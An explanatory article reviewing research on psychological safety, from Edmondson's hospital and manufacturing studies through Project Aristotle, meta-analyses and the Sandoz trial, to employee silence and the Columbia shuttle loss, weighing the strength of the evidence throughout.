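# Psychological safety: speaking up about errors, from Edmondson to AI labs

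## What is psychological safety, and how did Edmondson arrive at it?

Psychological safety is a belief, shared by the members of a team, that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. People take an interpersonal risk when they say something that could make them look ignorant, incompetent, negative or disruptive to colleagues, for example by admitting they gave a wrong dose or telling the boss that a plan is flawed. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard Business School, gave the term this meaning in 1999. It has since spread from management research to hospitals, software firms and, more recently, arguments about whether employees of AI companies can raise concerns about the systems they build. Psychological safety concerns how colleagues will react, so it is separate from employment contracts and whistleblower laws, which also affect whether people speak up. A team can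 have an open climate inside a company whose contracts penalize speaking up.

### The hospital study

The idea came out of a failed prediction, which Edmondson describes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*. In the early 1990s she was a doctoral student under J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard psychologist who studied cockpit crews. A group of medical researchers that included the surgeon Lucian Leape was measuring how often hospitals made drug errors, and Leape wondered whether teamwork mattered on the wards as it did in the cockpit. His question drew on a surprising aviation result. NASA researchers testing fatigue in a flight simulator had found that tired pilots made more individual mistakes than rested ones, but tired crews made fewer mistakes as crews. They had just spent days flying together and caught one another's slips.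 Edmondson expected that better hospital teams would likewise make fewer errors.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes the design and results of the 1996 paper of the same title. Trained investigators tracked drug errors for six months in eight units of two urban teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential written reports. Edmondson surveyed the nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied. Detected errors, including those that could have caused harm but did not, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units.

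The correlations were strong, but in the opposite direction from what was expected. Units had more detected errors when their members thought well of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of .74), rated their unit's performance highly (.76) or reported good relationships (.74). Edmondson controlled for severity of illness, in case the better units took sicker patients, and the result held.

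Edmondson came to think that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors in a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The first unit records 16 errors and the second records 9, so the second looks much safer even though it makes 50% more errors. Now suppose a new manager in the second unit persuades the staff to report 80% of their errors, and errors fall to 20. The unit now makes a third fewer errors, but its recorded count has risen from 9 to 16.

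Several pieces of evidence supported this reading. Edmondson split the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with the manager's coaching, while the correlation for errors that chart review also found was .31 and not statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if good managers affect what people report more than what they do. Drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with the unit variables she tested.

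Because Edmondson now had a stake in finding differences between the units, she also hired a research assistant, Andy Molinsky, who didn't know the error rates, the survey scores or her new hypothesis. He watched each unit for several days, interviewed staff on their breaks and ranked the eight units from most to least open. His ranking closely matched the detected error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. Nurses in the open units took it for granted that some errors would happen and that people should talk about them, while elsewhere a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that the punitive managers tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with the staff.

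Edmondson later described another piece of evidence as stronger than the 1996 figures show. She had added a survey item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people, and in Hidden Brain's *Making the Most of Your Mistakes* she calls it "profoundly, significantly correlated" with the error rates. In the 1996 figures, the correlation was .44 and was not statistically significant.

Edmondson studied only eight units, so one unusual ward can change the correlation considerably, and she found her explanation only after seeing the result it had to explain. The study also doesn't establish whether open units make fewer errors. Edmondson acknowledged in the paper that actual errors are "confounded inextricably" with detected ones. The study does support a narrower finding, that units in the same hospital differ in how freely people report mistakes and that this difference is correlated with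 how they see their immediate boss. This is a problem for anyone who manages by error counts, because the units most in need of improvement may supply the least information about what to improve.

### From a finding to a definition

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal ..." The term does not appear in the 1996 paper. She took it from Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis, whose 1965 book on organizational change discussed the psychological safety that individuals need to feel secure and capable of changing. Edmondson treated it as a property of teams. She reasoned that team members' beliefs about the risk of speaking up should converge because they work under the same boss and see what happens to the same colleagues. Team members usually don't state these beliefs or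 even notice that they hold them.

Psychological safety is close to two older ideas, trust and cohesion. Edmondson uses "trust" to mean an expectation that other people's future actions will favor one's interests, strong enough that one is willing to be vulnerable to them. Psychological safety includes this kind of trust, but it describes the climate of a whole team and also involves mutual respect. It differs from cohesion because a close-knit group can make disagreement harder. Edmondson cites groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way such groups suppress dissent. Psychological safety is easier to distinguish from cohesion than from trust, and Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not conclusively separate safety from trust.

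To measure the belief she wrote seven statements, which team members rate on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Among them are:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

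Agreeing with the first or last of these statements lowers the team's score. The researcher averages the answers within each team, which makes sense only if teammates broadly agree, as they did in Edmondson's data. The intraclass correlation is near zero when teammates' answers are no more alike than those of people on different teams. It was .39 for psychological safety and .03 for members' internal motivation, which teammates would not be expected to share.

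Researchers still use the scale, sometimes with changes. *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 study that used a Spanish version, dropped the statement that no one on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, because respondents tend to misread its double negative. Other researchers now analyze individuals' scores without averaging them by team. *Understanding the pathways to workplace flourishing* defends this practice for military units, where a private and an officer on the same team may experience psychological safety quite differently. The argument is reasonable, but an individual's score measures a personal perception rather than the shared one in the 1999 definition.

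### The model and its first test

Edmondson placed psychological safety in a causal chain that starts with two conditions, leader coaching and context support. Leader coaching means that the leader is around, available for consultation and willing to call the team together to discuss its progress. Context support is the information, training, expert help and rewards that the organization provides. Both should raise psychological safety. People watch a leader's reactions more closely than anyone else's, so a boss who answers a challenge without getting defensive shows everyone that it is safe to raise one. Adequate resources give a team less to be defensive about.

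Psychological safety should increase learning behavior, Edmondson's term for what a team does to find and correct problems, such as seeking feedback, asking for help, discussing errors and experimenting. Any of these can embarrass the person who starts it, while the benefit goes to the team. Someone who expects humiliation will tend to focus on the embarrassment and almost ignore the benefit.

The last step links learning behavior to performance. A team may well satisfy a customer by finding out, in time to change the design, that the customer wanted something else. Feeling safe does not do this on its own. Edmondson expected the link to be weak for some work, such as assembly on a machine-paced line, where there is little to discover and discussion uses up time.

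She tested the chain at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, which she called Office Design Incorporated. She studied 51 teams, from chair production crews to management groups, and 427 team members answered her survey. Another 135 people outside the teams, mostly managers who received their work, rated the teams' learning behavior and performance.

Psychological safety alone accounted for 63% of the variance in learning behavior as members rated it, and 35% as outside observers rated it (both figures are adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of predictors). The members' figure may be inflated because they rated both psychological safety and learning behavior, and someone who likes the team will probably score it well on everything. The observers' figure avoids that problem, but their ratings of learning and performance correlated at .81, so they may have been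 reporting a general impression of a good team. Edmondson recognized this and avoided any analysis that related the observers' two ratings to each other.

Context support clearly predicted psychological safety, while coaching narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Edmondson also tested team efficacy, a team's confidence that it can do its job, as an alternative predictor of learning behavior. Once she accounted for psychological safety, efficacy no longer predicted members' ratings of learning behavior, though it still predicted observers' ratings.

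For the final link, she used members' ratings of learning and observers' ratings of performance, a harder test because the ratings came from different people. Safety on its own predicted performance. When she added learning behavior to the same equation, learning remained significant but safety did not (safety's coefficient fell from .67 to .25, with p = .42). The model implies this pattern if safety improves performance through learning. But a small sample can produce the same pattern when two predictors overlap heavily, and these two correlated at .80. A rough 95% interval for safety's coefficient, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which still includes the original .67. The result is consistent with the proposed chain but doesn't rule out a direct effect of safety on performance.

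A survey taken at a single time can't show whether safety, learning or performance came first. Teams that perform well may relax and become more forgiving, so that performance produces safety. A gifted leader might also raise all three separately, and they would correlate even if none affected the others. Edmondson suspected a loop, in which someone takes a risk, nobody punishes it and the next risk becomes easier. Separating these possibilities takes repeated measurement or an experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of the chain from safety to learning to performance in other settings, and Google's internal Project Aristotle is the best-known case.

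Edmondson's interviews offer a little evidence about what caused the differences in learning. The Stain Team, a self-managed production crew, had poor context support because it kept losing members to other jobs in the plant, yet it scored high on learning. One member, Margie, explained that when the next people on the line found drips on a part, the team now thanked them and fixed it. Two years earlier, under a different leader and structure, the team had looked for something those people had done wrong. The company's publications teams are easier to compare, because three of them did the same job and outside managers rated their support about equally. One of the three had much lower psychological safety than the others (3.9, against 5.0 and 5.9) and the lowest learning score. A member of that team said that its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well." Neither case proves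 whether safety or learning came first, but both make it hard to attribute the differences to resources alone.

### Common misreadings

As the term has become popular, people have used it more loosely. In 2025 Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, a management researcher at Harvard's school of public health, listed six misconceptions about it in the Harvard Business Review article *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*.

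The most common misunderstanding of psychological safety is that it means being nice. A consultant told Edmondson and Kerrissey that her clients kept citing the absence of arguments as proof that a team was safe, which she saw as a warning sign. In her 1999 paper, Edmondson described psychological safety as confidence that the team will not "embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up", and members of a team that never argues haven't found out how the team would respond to disagreement. Edmondson and Kerrissey give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when some of President Kennedy's experts had grave doubts about the plan but kept quiet for fear of seeming unsupportive.

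Comfort is harder to distinguish from psychological safety, partly because Edmondson in 1999 described a climate in which people are "comfortable being themselves". The graduate student in the 2025 article confused the two when she asked to attend a large class remotely for the sake of her psychological safety. The article states that "Safety and comfort are not synonymous." A person can find a debate very unpleasant and still trust that they won't be punished for joining it.

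Both texts distinguish psychological safety from low standards. The 1999 paper rejects "a careless sense of permissiveness". The 2025 article treats standards as a separate dimension, according to a digest of it, Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*. A team can therefore feel safe but have low standards, or be frightened while working to high ones. Leaders can still correct poor work and punish bullying.

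More recently, people have confused psychological safety with getting their way. Executives told Edmondson and Kerrissey about debates that stalled because people whose ideas had met resistance called the process psychologically unsafe. Edmondson and Kerrissey respond that leaders should consider everyone's input but need not agree with it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*. This fits the 1999 scale, which has an item on whether members can bring up tough issues but none on whether their ideas are adopted.

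Job security is on the list too. Some Google employees saw the company's 2023 layoffs as a breach of psychological safety. The authors, who both disclose paid consulting for Google, replied that an employee who stood up at a town hall to criticize the layoffs was demonstrating that safety existed. One person's candor is weak evidence about a whole company, since a brave employee may speak up even where others are afraid. But the distinction between psychological safety and job security is sound, because employees can believe that colleagues will hear criticism fairly without having any assurance that they will keep their jobs.

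### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Three further terms describe what people do with a concern. Voice means raising ideas, concerns or problems at work with someone who might act on them. Silence means withholding an idea or concern that one thinks is relevant, and researchers also study people's reasons for doing so. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization, often beyond the normal chain of command.

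A nurse who tells the nurse manager about a wrong dose is using voice, while a colleague who saw the same dose and tells nobody is silent. If the manager suppresses the report and the nurse takes it to a regulator, that is whistleblowing. Edmondson's scale mainly concerns voice and silence, because all seven of its statements are about "this team". A nurse could truthfully give the team the best possible rating on every statement and still be fired for going to the regulator.

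## Does psychological safety make teams learn and perform better?

Edmondson's 1999 survey was consistent with the idea that psychological safety improves performance by helping teams learn, but a single survey couldn't establish which came first. Researchers have since run more than a hundred studies, most of them also surveys. In these studies, safer teams fairly consistently report more learning and, to a smaller extent, perform better. Whether safety causes the difference is much less certain, because the few randomized trials have mostly tested how to raise safety, not whether raising it improves performance.

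### Google's Project Aristotle

Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) describes the best-known study, Project Aristotle, in which the company's researchers tried to find out why some of its teams worked better than others. They studied 180 teams of three to fifty members, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales. They considered objective measures such as lines of code and bugs fixed, but Google's leaders came to see each one as flawed. More code isn't necessarily better code, and a team that fixes many bugs may have introduced many of them itself. The researchers settled on ratings by executives, team leaders and team members, plus sales against a quarterly quota.

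To find possible explanations they interviewed leaders and went through existing staff surveys, including over 250 items from the annual engagement survey. They then ran more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables. They looked for factors that predicted several of the four measures, held for different kinds of team and were consistently significant. Five factors emerged, which Google lists in order of importance:

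- psychological safety
- dependability, meaning that teammates finish good work on time
- structure and clarity about what each person should do
- meaning, or whether the work matters to the person doing it
- impact, or whether people think the work makes a difference

Google's account includes neither effect sizes nor a dataset, so an outsider can't tell whether psychological safety mattered slightly more than dependability or much more. Three of the four measures are opinions about the team. The fourth presumably existed only for the sales teams, so the engineering teams would have had only ratings. The number of variables also raises the risk of false positives. If 200 variables had nothing to do with effectiveness, about 10 of them would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold in any one model. Requiring a factor to hold across measures and team types removes many of these flukes,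 but testing the five factors on new teams would be a better check, and Google doesn't describe doing so.

The project also covered only one company, where it found no significant connection between a team's effectiveness and its size, its members' seniority or individual performance, or whether they sat in the same office. Google says that "less" depends on who is on the team, though people sometimes retell this as proof that it doesn't matter who is on a team. Google also warns that these variables may well matter elsewhere, and cites research that favors teams of fewer than ten. A company that hires very selectively will also have less variation in ability among its staff, which makes any effect of ability harder to detect.

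Google's account doesn't include other claims that are often added to it. It doesn't mention that the best teams gave everyone equal speaking time, or give a percentage of team performance that psychological safety explains. Google reports that executives rated some teams as effective twice as often as others, but attributes this to "a stronger team culture" and not to psychological safety alone. The account also doesn't describe an experiment in which Google made some teams safer and saw their results improve.

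### What the surveys add up to

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of the size of the relationship. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. They corrected the correlations for unreliability, estimating how strong each would be if the questionnaires contained no random error.

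| Outcome | Level | Corrected correlation | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | Groups | .52 | .44 to .60 | 27% |
| Task performance | Groups | .29 | .20 to .38 | 8% |
| Voice | Individuals | .31 | .26 to .35 | 10% |
| Task performance | Individuals | .43 | .31 to .56 | 18% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. For group performance, .29 × .29 is about .08, so differences in psychological safety are associated with about 8% of the variation in performance between groups. Suppose we split the groups in half on each measure. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a group in the safer half will land in the better-performing half about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That improvement is worth having if safety is the cause and is easy to raise, but it would explain only a small part of why some teams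 perform better than others.

Psychological safety is clearly more strongly related to learning than to performance, as Edmondson's model implies. Another meta-analysis, by Sanner and Bunderson in 2015, allows a rough check on whether learning explains the link with performance. According to Psych Safety's *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, they found a corrected correlation of .58 between safety and learning, and .39 between learning and performance. If safety affected performance only through learning, its correlation with performance should be about .58 × .39, or .23, but they found .32. Safety may therefore also affect performance in some other way, or people may rate everything about a team highly if they like it. The gap could also be an artifact of pooling different studies, since only 11 of them reported the correlation between learning and performance.

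The individual-level results give more reason to worry about subjective ratings of performance. Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of .40 between psychological safety and subjective ratings, such as those by supervisors. The correlation with objective measures, such as course results, was only .07, which accounts for half of one percent of the variance. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because, going by the coding printed under the table, the coefficient in the accompanying regression has the opposite sign to the one these averages imply. Still, these results give little support to the claim that psychological safety improves measurable individual output.

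Published studies of individual performance averaged .54, while unpublished ones averaged .19. A gap like this would appear if journals preferred striking results and researchers didn't submit disappointing ones. The published literature would then overstate the relationship, even if every study in it were sound.

Neither gap was statistically significant for groups, which is somewhat reassuring because Edmondson's theory is about teams. But the group analysis had only 33 samples, too few to rule out the problems found at the individual level. Its estimate of the gap between subjective and objective measures was close to zero, with a margin of error of about ±.2. Unpublished group studies had correlations about .12 lower than published ones (p = .09).

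Only 13% of the correlations in the meta-analysis came from different sources, such as employees rating safety and supervisors rating performance. Correlations were 27% higher when the same people supplied both ratings at the same time than when researchers separated both the sources and the timing. Correlations were still moderate and significant under the stricter design, so collecting both ratings from the same people at once doesn't explain the whole relationship.

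A single survey may also be a poor guide to a team's usual climate. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of psychological safety, taken six weeks apart, correlated only .27. Either safety changes quickly or people's answers depend a good deal on passing mood.

Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2023) graded the research for the CIPD, Britain's professional body for human resources, which published their review, *Psychological safety*, in February 2024. They judged the quality of the 89 included studies "rather low". Most were surveys taken at a single time, which received the lowest grade on their scale, and only eight studies earned a B or higher. They concluded that the evidence can't confirm cause and effect, and noted that some supposed results of psychological safety, such as team cohesion, may be among its causes. Yet they also concluded that leaders' style and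 skills "directly enhance (or undermine)" psychological safety, which is the kind of causal claim they warn against in their section on limitations.

The reviewers also found no study that measured the effect of an intervention designed to raise psychological safety, although one such study was already circulating as a working paper.

### The trial at Sandoz

In September 2021 managers at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis, began receiving emails about their one-to-one meetings with staff. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, had assigned the managers' teams at random to three groups. Two groups of managers received a request to meet each team member regularly, along with a one-page guide to what they should talk about:

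- The "needs" guide told managers to set daily work aside and ask what mattered to the person in the long run, such as career hopes, work-life balance or relationships in the team.
- The "tasks" guide told them to find out what was getting in the way of the person's best work, such as competing goals or faulty technology, and to help remove it.

Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits. The six-week intervention fell between two of the company's regular staff surveys, so the researchers could compare each team before and after.

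The 2022 draft describes a trial with about 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees. The current version is a chapter in *Managing Culture* that Fernández Castro (2025), listed as Castro in the draft, wrote with the same colleagues. It describes 684 randomized teams and bases its results on the 544 teams (4,349 employees) with complete data. Teams dropped out at nearly the same rate in all three groups, so the losses are unlikely to have produced the result.

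The survey measured team psychological safety by having employees score two statements from 0 to 100, one about feeling safe giving colleagues feedback and the other about whether the team values differing views. In the 2025 version, the needs meetings raised the average by 1.7 points (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 3.2), which is 2.04% of the control group's starting level of 82.9 and 14% of a standard deviation. The better-known figure of 2.2% comes from the 2022 draft, which calculated it on 508 teams.

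The tasks meetings produced a gain of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't establish that talking about needs works better than talking about tasks, because the two estimates are less than a point apart and each has a standard error of nearly 0.8.

These effects are small, but the intervention was small too. Managers received a few emails they were free to ignore, and many already held such meetings. Calendar data for 144 teams suggest that some managers did respond, since one-to-one meetings in the needs group rose by about 28%. The idea behind the needs guide had a much larger effect in an experiment with online participants by N. Y. Kim, which Capezio and colleagues list at 1.22 standard deviations, nearly nine times the effect at Sandoz. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes individuals and the other team averages, but the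 gap is a reason to be cautious about predicting a company program's effect from a laboratory result.

The needs meetings produced the largest gain, 4.9 points, among the third of teams that started with the lowest safety. The tasks meetings seemed to help the middle third, adding 2.9 points. Neither did much for the top third, whose scores already exceeded 90 and had little room to rise. Fernández Castro suggests that managers should build rapport first and address obstacles at work later. This is plausible, but the researchers treat the subgroup results as exploratory, and no team in the trial received the two kinds of meeting in sequence.

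In a separate survey, employees rated how free they felt to speak their minds in the organization as a whole without fear of negative consequences. Neither kind of meeting produced a detectable gain. The estimate for the needs meetings was 0.1 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to 1.9. That interval includes a rise as large as the one within teams, so the effect may have carried over to the wider company, but the trial provides no evidence that it did. Employees had been more guarded about the wider company from the start, with an average score of 74 compared with 83 for their own teams. They may come to trust the six or eight people they work with every day without trusting executives several levels up any more than before.

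The trial is good evidence that managers can affect psychological safety, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better managers simply had safer teams to begin with. The trial did not measure performance, so it is not evidence that safety improves performance. The closest measure was employees' answers about whether the company encouraged them to find better ways of working and to take informed risks. The 2022 draft found a positive but statistically insignificant change in these answers, while the abstract of a later version, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025), reports an improvement. Even a clear rise in output would have been hard to attribute to psychological safety, because the needs meetings also led employees to think better of their managers and feel more supported, and either change could affect performance on its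 own. The survey came soon after the six weeks ended, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

A newer trial comes closer to measuring what people do. Castro and colleagues trained supervisors in a randomized experiment across 80 branches of a large bank. The training reportedly improved psychological safety and increased the flow of critical knowledge from frontline employees to management. The same difficulty applies, because the training also improved leadership, and employees may have passed on more simply because their supervisors had become better listeners.

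### When more safety may not help

The meta-analyses report averages, but results vary a lot between studies. In the studies of group performance that Frazier and colleagues pooled, chance differences between samples explained only 22% of the spread. Much of the rest probably reflects real differences between settings, and the kind of work a team does seems to be one of them.

Edmondson had expected smaller benefits in routine work such as machine-paced assembly. Sanner and Bunderson tested this idea across 51 studies covering 3,687 teams. They used occupational databases to score how knowledge-intensive the jobs were, based on their complexity, need for creativity and need to make sense of unclear situations. Psych Safety reports correlations between safety and performance of .36 to .40 for work above the median on these features, compared with .15 to .27 for work below it. The highest of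 these correlations accounts for 16% of the variance in performance, and the lowest for 2%.

Researchers have also mostly studied the kind of work where the relationship is strongest. About four in five of the field studies on learning involved jobs above the median for creativity. The usual averages are therefore probably too high for the workforce as a whole, though there was still a weaker relationship in routine work.

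Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli argued in 2023 that for routine work, the returns to psychological safety decline as it rises. An ordinary correlation is badly suited to detecting this because it fits one straight line through all the teams. If moving from fear to moderate safety helps a great deal, and moving from moderate to very high safety does nothing or does some damage, the line will still slope upward, wrongly implying that the safest teams would gain from becoming safer still. Managers who read only the average correlation cannot tell which part of the curve their own team is on.

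Safety can also make it easier to propose something bad. Frazier and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearsall and Ellis in which psychologically safe teams were more likely to cheat if their members had a strongly utilitarian outlook, judging actions by their results. Suggesting cheating is an interpersonal risk, just as admitting a mistake is, and a team that never punishes people for what they say makes both less risky. Cangiano's *How Safe Is Too Safe?* (2026) proposes a framework for harms of this kind. Researchers have studied these harms much less than the benefits, so it isn't clear how common they are.

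Defenders of psychological safety reply that it was never supposed to work alone. Edmondson and Kerrissey treat high standards as a separate requirement, so a team that is safe but slack or dishonest needs better standards, not more fear. A 2019 study that Edmondson co-wrote, cited by Capezio and colleagues, gives some support to the idea that safety works in combination with other things. In that study, teams that were keen to learn did so only when psychological safety was also high.

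The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "safety improves performance" to "safety improves performance in teams that also have high standards". A survey that measures safety alone can't test the new claim. Researchers would have to measure standards separately, before they know how well each team performed. Otherwise a defender could explain any safe team that does badly by saying that its standards must have been too low, and no result could count against the theory.

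## Why do people who see a danger stay silent or go unheard?

Edmondson expected psychological safety to improve performance largely by getting people to say what they know. People who see a problem may keep quiet because they are afraid or because they believe speaking up would change nothing, and these two causes call for different remedies. People may also speak up and still be unable to get the danger addressed, as happened to engineers during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia.

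### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They most often mentioned a colleague's or boss's poor performance (37.5% of the sample) and problems in how the organization worked (35%). One in five mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. They gave these reasons, often several at once:

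- being labeled a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer (30%)
- damaging a relationship they relied on (27.5%)
- futility, or the feeling that speaking up would make no difference (25%)
- retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%)
- harming or embarrassing someone else (20%)

Outright punishment comes fourth. Many interviewees worried that colleagues would gradually stop trusting and cooperating with a "troublemaker", who then couldn't get work done and would eventually do badly at the job. A rule against firing people for raising concerns wouldn't prevent this.

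The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study of speaking up, so their 85% rate of silence is not an estimate for workers in general. The interviews are more useful for understanding how silence spreads. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to someone else.

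Some of these lessons become rules that people follow without thinking about them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied such taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, first in interviews at a large corporation and then in surveys. They developed measures of five:

- The boss will take criticism of a process personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
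- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These beliefs helped to predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012) describes how people acquire them from past dealings with authority. People may then apply them to a boss who has done nothing to justify them. The beliefs are also hard to correct, because someone who never goes over a boss's head never finds out what would have happened. They don't always feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that reluctance can be felt as "a sense of inappropriateness". An employee could honestly tell a surveyor that the team is safe and still withhold a concern because raising it feels inappropriate.

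In a meta-analysis, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, 2021) found that voice and silence correlate at only −.15, so differences in one account for about 2% of the variance in the other. Researchers had previously assumed that anything that increases voice reduces silence by the same amount. A person either speaks or stays silent on a single issue, but over several months the same person may raise many concerns and hold back many others.

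Voice and silence also seem to have different causes. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, perceived impact, the belief that one's input can change things, accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the model explained, and psychological safety accounted for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. A six-month panel study found the same pattern, and neither voice nor silence predicted later changes in safety or perceived impact. This makes it less likely that voice and silence affect safety and perceived impact rather than the reverse, though something unmeasured could still affect all four.

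This seems to conflict with the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which a quarter of the sample gave futility as a reason for silence. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The interviewers asked people to explain particular occasions, when not speaking is the same as staying silent. Sherf and colleagues looked at how much people withhold overall, and someone who thinks complaining is pointless may stop looking for things to complain about, and so have less to withhold. In either case, a manager who makes a team safe but never acts on what it reports has dealt with only one of the two problems. Research Square's account of the study recommends telling employees what happened to their ideas, including why the company dropped some of them.

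Morrison, one of the three interviewers, reviewed 158 more recent papers in 2023. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, she found that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. Employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb harmony.

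The largest gap she identified concerns ethics. The standard questionnaires don't cover reporting fraud, harassment or other misconduct, so researchers know much more about why employees suggest improvements than about why they expose wrongdoing. Findings about speaking up on everyday work issues may not apply to whistleblowing, where the accused may have much more to lose.

### The loss of Columbia

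Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). It struck around the reinforced carbon panels that protect the wing's leading edge from the heat of re-entry.

Engineers reviewing the launch film saw the strike on Columbia's wing the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, Bob Page, who chaired the review group, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. That same afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the impact, senior managers agreed that it posed no safety problem.

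Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, co-led the Debris Assessment Team, which formed to estimate the damage. The team used a model called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles on the wing's underside, but the engineers knew that it usually overestimated damage and judged that the tiles would hold. They also judged from tests with ice that foam wouldn't get through the carbon panels. They badly wanted to know where the foam had hit.

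On January 21 Rocha emailed Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The whole team supported the request. Another manager, Bob White, had called a senior shuttle official, Lambert Austin, on behalf of worried employees. By the next morning Hale and Austin had contacted the Defense Department.

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The accident board's full report lists the people she asked, and none of them belonged to the Debris Assessment Team. The people she asked knew of no official requirement, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said that she hadn't known the team wanted images. The team mistook the cancellation for a final answer to its own request.

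A contractor's manager told the team's other leader, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". To show that the need was mandatory, the engineers had to know how bad the damage was, which they couldn't learn without images. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding readers of the NASA posters that said "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

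The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own office. Rocha declined because he thought managers would still have to agree, and that they wouldn't do so without definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised his concern with a flight director anyway. The director checked and replied that he considered it "a dead issue". Meanwhile Mission Control told the crew about the strike, mainly so that a reporter's question wouldn't surprise them, and assured them there was no concern about re-entry.

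On January 24 so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarized those findings for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said the analysis showed no danger to the flight. Ham restated this as a repair job to be done after landing, and the official minutes did not mention the foam. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

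Both kinds of silence appear in this story. Team members told investigators that peers and managers might have ridiculed them if they had pressed harder. Rocha didn't send the email for a reason much like the belief that you shouldn't go over your boss's head, and he declined Conte's offer because he thought accepting would be futile. Yet he and his colleagues had already asked for images three times by separate routes, and he had argued about the danger with Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted.

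Rank and organizational boundaries help explain why speaking up wasn't enough. Schomburg had easy access to senior managers and told them that the damage was a maintenance matter. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, but the managers consulted nobody else. The Debris Assessment Team had sent its request through the engineering directorate, so managers thought it was something the engineers wanted rather than a mission need.

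Managers had also classified the strike before they knew how serious it was. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and a review before the previous launch had accepted this as grounds to keep flying. Ham privately called that reasoning "lousy". But she mostly asked what the foam meant for the next launch, which could have been delayed if the foam was found to be dangerous.

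The burden of proof may have mattered most. The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. Suppose the engineers had thought there was a 5% chance of fatal damage. If managers had asked them whether the shuttle was unsafe, they would have had to answer "probably not". But a 5% chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of about a third of a life, and that is a strong reason to photograph the shuttle.

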